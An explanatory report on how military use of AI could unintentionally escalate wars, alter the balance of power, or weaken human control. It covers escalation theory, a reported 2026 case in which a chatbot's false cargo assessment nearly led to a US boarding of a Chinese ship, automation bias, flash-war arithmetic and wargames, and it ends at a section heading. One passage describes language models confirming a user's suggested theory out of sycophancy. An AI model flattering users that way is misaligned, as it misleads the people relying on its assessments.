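# How AI could unintentionally escalate conflict, shift the balance of power or weaken human control

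## What do escalation, the balance of power and human control mean here?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets and steer drones. Governments have also begun to adopt language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, reason and, with tools, carry out tasks. According to *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each reached agreements in late 2024 that brought their models to US government agencies through defence-industry partners. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns weapons that might kill the wrong people. But AI could also make war more likely, shift military and economic power between states and companies, or leave people with less say over the use of force, all without anyone intending it.

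### Escalation and its four types

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds depend on perception, so one side may see escalation where the other does not. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target in Bosnia purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. Attacks can also add up to a major effect without any one of them crossing a threshold, as when American submarines wore down Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War until Japan's economy collapsed.

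Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder of possible actions, ranked from diplomatic protest to full nuclear war. The best-known version, by the American strategist Herman Kahn, has 44 rungs. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (James Johnson, 2021) points out that states can skip rungs or climb back down. Two rivals can also believe they are on different rungs. New weapons make that confusion more likely because rivals have no shared view of where a drone swarm or a cyberattack on a radar network belongs on the ladder.

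*Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (Lin, 2012) distinguishes four ways a conflict can escalate. Two imaginary rival states, Arda and Belmar, lie on either side of a strait.

- **Deliberate:** Arda is losing a skirmish over an island, so it bombs a port on Belmar's mainland to force a settlement. It knows it has crossed a line.
- **Inadvertent:** Arda jams a coastal radar to protect a patrol aircraft and thinks nothing of it. Belmar relies on the same radar to warn of missiles and takes the jamming for the start of an attack.
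- **Accidental:** An Ardan drone malfunctions, crosses the strait and fires on a barracks. Nobody in Arda's government ordered the strike.
- **Catalytic:** A militant group sabotages Belmar's power grid and leaves traces that point to Arda. Belmar retaliates, and Arda believes it is the victim of an unprovoked attack.

The first three have real precedents. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War was deliberate escalation. The standard example of inadvertent escalation is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China tried to signal that it would fight if United Nations forces kept advancing north, but the signal was too subtle for the United States, and China did not realise that it had failed. Historians assumed for decades that the threshold was the approach to the Yalu River on the Chinese border, but later work with Chinese records suggests it was the 38th parallel,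 far to the south. Accidental escalation occurred in 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night. The exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. A catalytic nuclear war has never occurred (Johnson, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*).

Different types of escalation need different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because a side that escalates without meaning to doesn't know it has a choice to make. According to Morgan and colleagues, that side first needs to learn where the other's thresholds lie. Reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement reduce accidental escalation. Catalytic escalation depends largely on whether the victim can identify the real attacker. Real crises mix these types. For example,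 a third party's forged attack may work only because the victim already expects its rival to strike first.

### Posen's three causes, and what AI might add

The most developed account of the inadvertent type comes from the political scientist Barry Posen, in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). Posen considered a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. To fight it well, NATO would suppress Soviet air-defence radars and attack Soviet ballistic missile submarines in the Arctic. Those submarines were part of the Soviet second-strike force, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. Soviet leaders might therefore see their warning system and their means of retaliation weaken at the same time, even though NATO had not decided to use nuclear weapons, and feel pressure to fire their own while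 they still could. Escalation of this kind results from ordinary military operations and requires neither a blunder nor a leader who prefers nuclear war. It is also hard to warn against because, as Morgan and colleagues remark, no Soviet leader could have told NATO where the country was most exposed, although an American academic could publish the argument.

Posen traced the danger to three causes, and Johnson takes each of them and asks what AI does to it.

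The security dilemma is the tendency of one state's defensive measures to make others less safe. Rivals often cannot tell whether a weapon is for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and respond in kind. AI worsens the dilemma when it helps a state find hidden weapons, such as submarines or mobile missile launchers. The tracking software may be part of a purely defensive plan, but the weapons' owner sees a threat to its deterrent. Johnson adds that digital systems give armed forces new capabilities but also create a weakness once those forces depend on them. If an enemy can exploit that weakness, both sides have some reason to strike first.

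AI could also increase or reduce the fog of war, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's famous idea of the confusion that surrounds any fight. Johnson expects floods of data, forged material and shorter deadlines to drive leaders towards mental shortcuts. But Johnson allows in the same article that AI could reduce the confusion. Better early warning, for instance, might help Beijing tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one and so avoid a false alarm.

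The last cause is offensive doctrine, meaning war plans that favour striking early and deep. Morgan and colleagues found in 2008 that Chinese and American doctrine both emphasised surprise and speed, and that neither seemed to account for how an opponent in a limited war might react. AI can improve the targeting and guidance used in such plans. Where a country runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, a strike meant to blind the conventional forces can look like the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

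The European war that Posen analysed never happened, so nobody has observed the full sequence. Johnson's extension is theoretical, with illustrations, and he concedes that the effect of the newer disinformation techniques on a nuclear crisis is untested. His work suggests where to look for these mechanisms, but it does not estimate how often they would operate or whether the calming effects would outweigh the others.

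### Unintended by whom?

An outcome can be unintended by the developer who built an AI system, by the operator who used it, or by the government that is responsible for the result, and one of them may intend an outcome that the others don't. Suppose a company sells software that finds ships in satellite images, and a naval analyst uses it exactly as the manual directs. From the results, the government concludes that it can locate nearly all of a rival's missile submarines this year, though perhaps not next year, and it attacks. The government chose that war, but neither the analyst nor the company intended it. If a malfunctioning drone shells a barracks, however, all three would have prevented it if they could.

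This distinction partly answers a good objection. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) argues that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" and that history offers few examples of wars that broke out without authorisation from political leaders, who often hold back when the stakes are high. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and Washington still chose not to retaliate. That record is strong evidence against the idea of machines dragging passive governments into war, but much weaker evidence that leaders won't authorise an attack because a report was wrong or because waiting looked dangerous.

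The subject therefore includes preventive war, even though someone orders it. In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival to keep it from growing stronger later. The subject also includes the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

### The balance of power, real and imagined

The balance of power is the military and economic capacity of states relative to one another, so a country can grow richer and better armed every year and still become relatively weaker if others gain more. AI could shift the balance through better weapons, faster economic growth, or control of the chips and data centres that run the models. Companies also affect the balance because they own much of this computing capacity.

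Beliefs about the balance of power can matter as much as the balance itself, because governments act on what they expect from a war. Johnson draws here on bargaining theories of war, which hold that because fighting brings losses, rivals usually have some settlement available that both would prefer. Suppose Arda and Belmar dispute territory worth 100 to each, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both put Arda's chance of victory at 60 per cent, Arda expects 50 from war (60 minus 10), while Belmar expects 30 (40 minus 10) and would concede up to 70. Any deal that gives Arda between 50 and 70 suits both. Now suppose Arda acquires a military AI system and becomes convinced that its chance is 80 per cent, while Belmar is unimpressed and puts Arda's chance at 50 per cent. Arda now wants at least 70 and Belmar will concede at most 60, so no deal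 suits both, whether or not the system works.

Mistakes of this sort already occur. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to credit the American military with more AI capability than open sources support, and often cite outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and deployments. Overestimating a rival can make a government more cautious, as it would make Belmar more willing to concede. It can also contribute to an arms race, or persuade a government that its position will worsen if it waits.

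### Where people stand in relation to the machine

AI can be used in decisions about force in two ways. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Erskine and Miller make a similar distinction about the decision to go to war. AI might advise leaders who still make the final decision, or a state might in effect delegate starting hostilities to an automated defence, such as one that responds to cyberattacks on its own.

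Military writers describe the human role with the image of a loop. With a person *in* the loop, an air-defence battery, for example, finds a target but fires only when an operator approves. With a person *on* the loop, it fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With people *out* of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene. One battery may be capable of all three, so the terms describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself.

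Official language is less precise than this. According to the standfirst of Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft intended to define it. Systems would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, permit manual control if something fails, and keep records of how they selected targets. A weapon with a person only on the loop could meet all these requirements.

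Effective human control requires a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee this. An operator with only a few seconds and one screen may approve whatever appears on it, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### A chain of four steps

A claim that AI will lead to war, or to a loss of control, usually compresses several separate claims into one. They are easier to test apart:

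1. Some property of an AI system changes the information people have, the time they have, or what their forces can do.
2. That change alters a decision, so that someone acts differently from how they would have acted without the system.
3. The opponent responds.
4. The two sides contain the response, or they fail to.

Johnson recounts a 2016 episode that followed these steps, although it began with an ordinary fake news story. A website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria (step one). Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power (step two). Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious (step three), and the matter ended there (step four).

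Experiments can inform the first two steps of the chain by showing that a model gives bad advice or that officers rely on it too heavily. They provide little evidence about the last two steps, but history is somewhat reassuring there. Lin-Greenberg points out that Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 crossed an obvious line but did not start a full-scale war. Such restraint requires time and some way for the two sides to communicate. An AI system that shortens the time for a decision at step one may also leave less time for a correction at step four.

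## How can a wrong AI assessment bring states close to fighting?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by the American broadcaster CNN on 18 September. If their sources are right, the chatbot's mistake led the United States to send up military aircraft for a confrontation with China, another nuclear power.

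### The Chinese ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) sets out the steps as CNN's sources described them. The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the nuclear conclusion. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials then looked harder at the evidence behind the report, found the error and halted the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

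This account comes from people CNN did not name. Four gave the outline, and two described the boarding party. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter's retelling of the CNN story, credits the detail about the aircraft to one of those two and a fifth person. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far off the answer was, or whether a better model would have avoided the mistake.

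The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, and said the department was committed to rigorous verification, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Beijing had not commented when Europa Press published its article.

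Within days three senior Democratic senators asked the administration to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports that in October the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations.

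In this episode, false information reached commanders and they acted on it, which are the first two steps of the four-step chain. China never had to respond, so the claim that the episode "almost started a war" depends on the other two steps, which nobody observed. A forced boarding would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but such disputes can stay contained. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors found none, and China protested angrily but did not fight. Boarding a ship by force during a war is riskier than an agreed inspection in port, though nobody can measure how much riskier.

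### The chatbot's error and the missing checks

News reports call the chatbot's error a hallucination, meaning output that a model has made up. The senators' letter refers more cautiously to a "potential" hallucination. The model could have invented the cargo, but it could also have misread an ambiguous entry or repeated a mistake already in the intelligence.

Each of these errors needs a different check. If analysts had to link every claim to a document, they would notice an invented cargo because no document would support it. A misread entry would pass that test, and only someone who knows the subject and reads the original would catch it. If the original was wrong, even that reader would need a separate source to find the error.

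The human failures are easier to identify. The analyst passed on the answer without noticing it was false. The second use of AI put the answer into a format that readers associate with vetted intelligence, without adding any evidence. Officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that the report carried no clear warning. Commanders launched aircraft before anyone had traced the central claim to its source.

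These weaknesses extend beyond one analyst. According to Schuler's account of the CNN story, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Maritime Executive adds that CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors.

The people who might do the checking are scarce too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, has said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017, The Decoder reports. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to a report by the Government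 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that public alarm about rogue AI has distracted from dangers like this one, in which a model misleads the people directly supervising it. The case partly supports him, because nothing in it required an AI with aims of its own. However, people also stopped the operation. They were late to ask where the claim came from, but they still had enough time and authority to do so.

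### Why people believe a wrong answer

Language models can state false claims as fluently as true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces part of the problem to how developers train and grade models. Most tests give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains, much as a student gains by guessing in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Intelligence analysts are supposed to state how confident they are in a judgement and why, but a chatbot's answer may leave this out or express a level of confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

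A model may also agree too readily with its user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that five AI assistants tended to shift their answers towards views the user had expressed. Human raters sometimes preferred a convincing answer that matched their own view to a correct one, so developers who train on such ratings can accidentally reinforce the habit. An analyst who asks whether a manifest could conceal weapons parts has already suggested a theory. If the chatbot confirms it, the analyst may treat the answer as a second opinion when it partly repeats the analyst's own suggestion. The wording of the question about the Chinese ship is not public, so this is only a possible cause of that error.

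Automation bias then affects how people use the AI's assessment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to a human analyst and others received advice attributed to an AI system, after which they could change their answers.

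People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent also mattered. A short introductory course could turn a sceptical officer into an overconfident one. However, the participants were members of the public, and no one's life depended on their answers.

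Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent among the inexperienced and 46 per cent among the very experienced. Analysts who read intercepted messages do different work, but they also have to interpret ambiguous evidence, and they have an enemy to worry about.

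The volume of work makes careful checking harder. The official who spoke to Europa Press said that the American military monitors and assesses hundreds of potential threats every day. If the number were 300 and one assessment in a thousand contained a serious error, there would be about 110 serious errors a year to catch. AI can speed up the drafting of reports without helping the people who must read them. And when a ship is moving, an official who takes another day to check may lose the chance to board it.

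Herbert Lin, who devised the four types of escalation described earlier, and the psychologist Paul Slovic argue in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020) that the leaders at the end of this process rely heavily on quick, intuitive feeling when they face decisions about nuclear weapons, which served human ancestors well but copes badly with such stakes. Feelings barely register the difference between thousands of deaths and millions. When a leader has to weigh national security against the lives of foreigners, security tends to win outright because it is the easiest aim to defend. Slovic and Lin worried mainly about social media, which delivers short, emotional messages at great speed.

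Slovic and Lin's argument would also apply to a report that a hostile cargo is nuclear. If they are right, a person in the loop who reacts to a frightening summary may add little of the deliberation that human review is meant to provide. But much of their evidence comes from studies of ordinary people making hypothetical choices. Real leaders have advisers and procedures to slow them down, and they have often held back.

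### How much one alarm should count

When attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alerts. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. If an attack is under way on 1 occasion in 10,000, only about 1 alert in 11 would signal a real attack, although most people would expect an alert to mean that an attack is nearly certain.

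If an attack is under way on 100 of a million occasions, the system detects 99 of them. It also gives about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 occasions when there is no attack. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alerts are real, so the chance of attack after a single alert is about 9 per cent. That is 900 times the original chance and justifies urgent investigation, but the alert is still about ten times more likely to be false than true.

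A second system of the same quality can reliably check the first system's alerts if the two systems' errors are independent. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and repeat only 1 of the 1,000 false alarms, so the chance of a real attack is 99 per cent when both systems raise an alert. But if the second system reuses the first one's output, it repeats every false alarm, and the chance stays at 9 per cent.

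Most real systems fall in between, because they share sensors, databases or training data. The table shows how strong the evidence from two alerts is as the overlap grows. In every row except the last, the second system still detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

| How often the second system repeats a false alarm from the first | Chance of attack after both alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (fully independent) | 99% |
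| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| 1 time in 2 | 16% |
| Every time (a copy) | 9% |

If the second system repeats even one in ten of the first system's false alarms, the chance of a real attack is only about even when both systems give an alert.

The case of the Chinese ship has the same structure. Feng quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. That works only if the sources are independent. A chatbot's answer, a formatted report based on it and a commander's briefing based on the report may look like three pieces of evidence when there is only one. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a related concern that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems could give leaders making nuclear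 decisions false confidence in the information they receive.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. If a government believes the chance of attack is 1 in 100, a single alert from the same system raises that estimate to 91 per cent. That may be reasonable in a real crisis, when attacks are more likely. But if the government's fear is mistaken, an alert from an accurate system will make it nearly certain of an attack. Better sensors alone can't prevent this. Somebody also has to estimate how likely the threat was before the alarm, and nobody has a reliable figure for a nuclear attack or for a secret cargo on one particular ship.

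### Could AI correct human misperception?

People misjudge their rivals without AI too, as the *Yinhe* incident shows, so AI's errors should be compared with human ones. A model can read far more than an analyst can, doesn't tire, and can search for evidence against a theory that all the analysts share. As noted earlier, the political scientist James Johnson conceded that better early warning might help Beijing tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. If an AI system prevented a mistaken attack in this way, the public would probably never hear of it.

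AI analysis already has some claimed successes. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and found twice as many companies engaged in suspicious trade as analysts had found unaided. The firm later credited generative AI with predicting Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. Such a warning would have been valuable, but the firm was describing its own product. A single correct forecast also doesn't show how many wars the same methods predicted that never happened, and the false-alarm calculation requires that number.

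Controlled experiments partly support the optimists. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), pooled results from 106 experiments, mostly in civilian settings. On average, people with AI assistance did better than people without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall against the better one was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision.

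Adding the AI improved results on tasks that people did better than the AI, but adding people worsened results when the AI was already better. This may be because people who know a task well can also tell when to overrule a machine. That skill is hardest to develop for rare events such as a surprise attack, because nobody gets enough practice to learn which alarms to trust.

In the reported case, the analyst used AI twice, but neither use tested the claim. How an organisation uses a model may therefore matter as much as how accurate the model is. An analyst could reach a judgement first and then ask a model to argue against it. A second team could give a different model the original manifest, without the first conclusion, and ask for innocent explanations of the same entries. Either arrangement would make the two assessments less likely to share an error, although two models trained on similar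 text may still miss the same things.

Checks of this kind take time, and delay can be dangerous too. If the cargo had really been nuclear components, a long review might have let the ship reach port. Officials can usually follow a merchant ship for a few more hours while someone reads the manifest, but a government that believes missiles are in the air has only minutes to decide.

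## Can fast automated systems turn a small clash into a war?

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to find the mistake. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about clashes in which nobody would have that time. In *A Million Mistakes a Second*, a 2018 article in *Foreign Policy* magazine, he calls this danger a "flash war". Autonomous weapons on opposing sides would react to each other faster than people could follow, and an accident could grow into a war before anyone stopped it.

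Scharre argues that competition pushes each side to hand more decisions to machines, even if it would rather not, because a force that reacts faster has an advantage. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made worse decisions but made them sooner. Each side can test its own weapons, but rivals keep their software secret, so nobody can test how the two sets will behave together. In his report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre adds that thousands of copies of one weapon can make the same mistake at once, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes.

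No war has yet been fought at machine speed. Armed forces have had automatic defences against incoming missiles since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, and Scharre thinks that large-scale fighting beyond human speed might be several decades away. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more dismissive, joking that war at machine speed will always be ten years off. Technologists have long promised such warfare, which is a good reason to doubt the timetable, but that doesn't show that the weapons, if they arrived, couldn't turn a small clash into a war.

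### The stock market crash of 2010

Scharre's main precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, in which a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program ignored the price and aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, so it sold faster whenever trading grew heavier. High-speed trading firms and other buyers absorbed the first sales, but within 13 minutes offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

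The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied. About 23 minutes later it had almost recovered, although some individual shares kept falling for a while.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trading records and found that the fastest firms behaved much as they had on the previous three days. This supports Scharre's argument by suggesting that a crash can happen while most of the machines are working normally. But speed was only part of the cause. The short-term traders, fast and slow, never held a combined total of more than 6,000 contracts, so a hurried sale of 75,000 would have strained them however fast they traded. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation connected to the crash.

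The analogy with the crash fails because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, while rival states have no authority above them that could halt their weapons, as Scharre himself points out. A month after the crash, for example, regulators approved rules that stop trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Arda and Belmar, the two imaginary rivals from earlier, could agree to a pause, but each would have to trust that the other's weapons had really stopped. Exchanges can also cancel absurd trades afterwards, but military losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed.

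In another respect, the analogy with automated trading is too alarming. A trading program can keep sending orders within milliseconds until its money runs out, but a missile needs time to reach its target, and a ship that has fired all its missiles must reload. Attacks and responses one second apart are plausible only between weapons already close together, or in jamming and cyberattacks.

### A simple model of a clash

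Suppose Arda makes a small attack with a force of 1. Belmar answers with *k* times the force it observes, Arda responds by the same rule, and so on. The *n*th reply then has a force of *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 1.2, each reply is 20% stronger than the attack before it, and the 13th is more than ten times as strong as the first attack.

| Response ratio (*k*) | What happens | Time at ten minutes per reply | Time at one second per reply |
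|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls to a tenth after 11 replies | 1 hour 50 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 1.1 | Grows tenfold after 25 replies | 4 hours 10 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 1.2 | Grows tenfold after 13 replies | 2 hours 10 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 2 | Grows tenfold after 4 replies | 40 minutes | 4 seconds |

Whether the clash grows depends on the response ratio, but faster replies leave people less time to intervene. At a ratio of 0.8, the attacks add up to five times the first one, and faster machines would only end the clash sooner. At 1.2, a minister who needs half an hour to contact the other capital could still act in the slow version but would be far too late in the fast one.

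The ratio can exceed 1 even if neither side wants escalation. If each side intends to inflict nine-tenths of the damage it suffered but overestimates that damage by a third, the real ratio is 1.2. But one restrained side can be enough to end the clash. If Arda's ratio is 1.2 and Belmar's is 0.8, the violence shrinks by 4 per cent with each pair of replies, because 1.2 times 0.8 is 0.96.

Real governments don't respond in a fixed ratio. They may become more cautious as losses grow, or respond much more strongly once people die. Geography and weapons matter too. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) argues that the side that attacks effectively first usually wins at sea, and that a smaller navy could become the larger one within minutes by launching a surprise missile salvo. A captain who believes this has a reason to answer a minor attack with every weapon on board. The same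 report predicts that the United States and China would disrupt each other's communications in a war, which would make it harder to tell an automated fleet to stop.

People also need longer to understand a fast event than to react to it. Scharre's 2016 report illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Several failures and automatic safety responses followed one another within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents". He argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, some combination of small failures will eventually get past every safeguard. An officer watching two drone fleets fight would have the same difficulty understanding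 events, made worse because one fleet would belong to an enemy.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

The model doesn't settle whether automated forces would have a ratio above or below 1. The best-known attempt to explore this is a RAND wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used that choice to signal resolve. Giving forces more autonomy may impress an opponent, but it also leaves fewer people who can hold fire.

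The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared. Instead the fighting spread until people died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". According to the study, machines would probably also be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly an opponent's attempts to calm things down. In the model, Belmar might send a deliberately weak reply and Arda's software might not recognize it as such an attempt.

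That is evidence that informed players could end up in a flash war without intending to, but weak evidence of how likely one is. The game used no real weapons, so the result depended on how designers and players imagined the machines would behave.

Later exercises have mostly been about other questions. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a game about a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030, with large uncrewed fleets on both sides. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts involved concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to. This fits the arithmetic above, in which one side's restraint can be enough to prevent escalation. But the game compared possible rules and did not measure how the machines would respond to each other.

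In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran crisis games in which it randomly varied a rival's level of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies. The finding counts against the idea that people escalate merely because the other side has AI. It doesn't address Scharre's main worry, which is what happens when people no longer choose each reply.

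### When nobody is on board

Many of these future clashes would begin with the loss of a machine. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how officers respond to such a loss. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

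None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed measures such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights, or a route further from the border. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, even though two of them had discussed the danger of unwanted escalation.

Seven games are too few for statistical conclusions, though a separate survey experiment with military officers had broadly similar results. The teams also faced a written scenario, with no live opponent to respond to their moves. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) also raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as the American teams did.

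One pair of real incidents suggests that Russian leaders, at least, might respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in June 2019, President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Countries don't always attack after losing a crewed aircraft, either. When North Korea killed 31 Americans by shooting down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, the United States mobilised large forces but did not strike.

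However, if less is lost in each clash, clashes may become more common. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about Lin-Greenberg's later work, reports his view that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, which become more frequent but generally less intense. A CNAS survey of experts and the public found almost 70 per cent willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. If drones made clashes five times as common and each clash a fifth as likely to become a war, the overall risk of war would be unchanged.

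Frequent small clashes might also each look harmless but together make a serious crisis more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to smaller wars that don't pit great powers directly against each other. It estimates their indirect danger by multiplying three things: how much a smaller conflict destabilises relations between the great powers, how often those powers have crises anyway, and how often such crises turn into war.

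Lin-Greenberg's teams held back after discussing what a drone was worth. An automated defence that fires back at the launcher within seconds would leave no time for that discussion, and if the launcher has a crew, the first deaths would follow almost immediately.

### Four incidents that did not become wars

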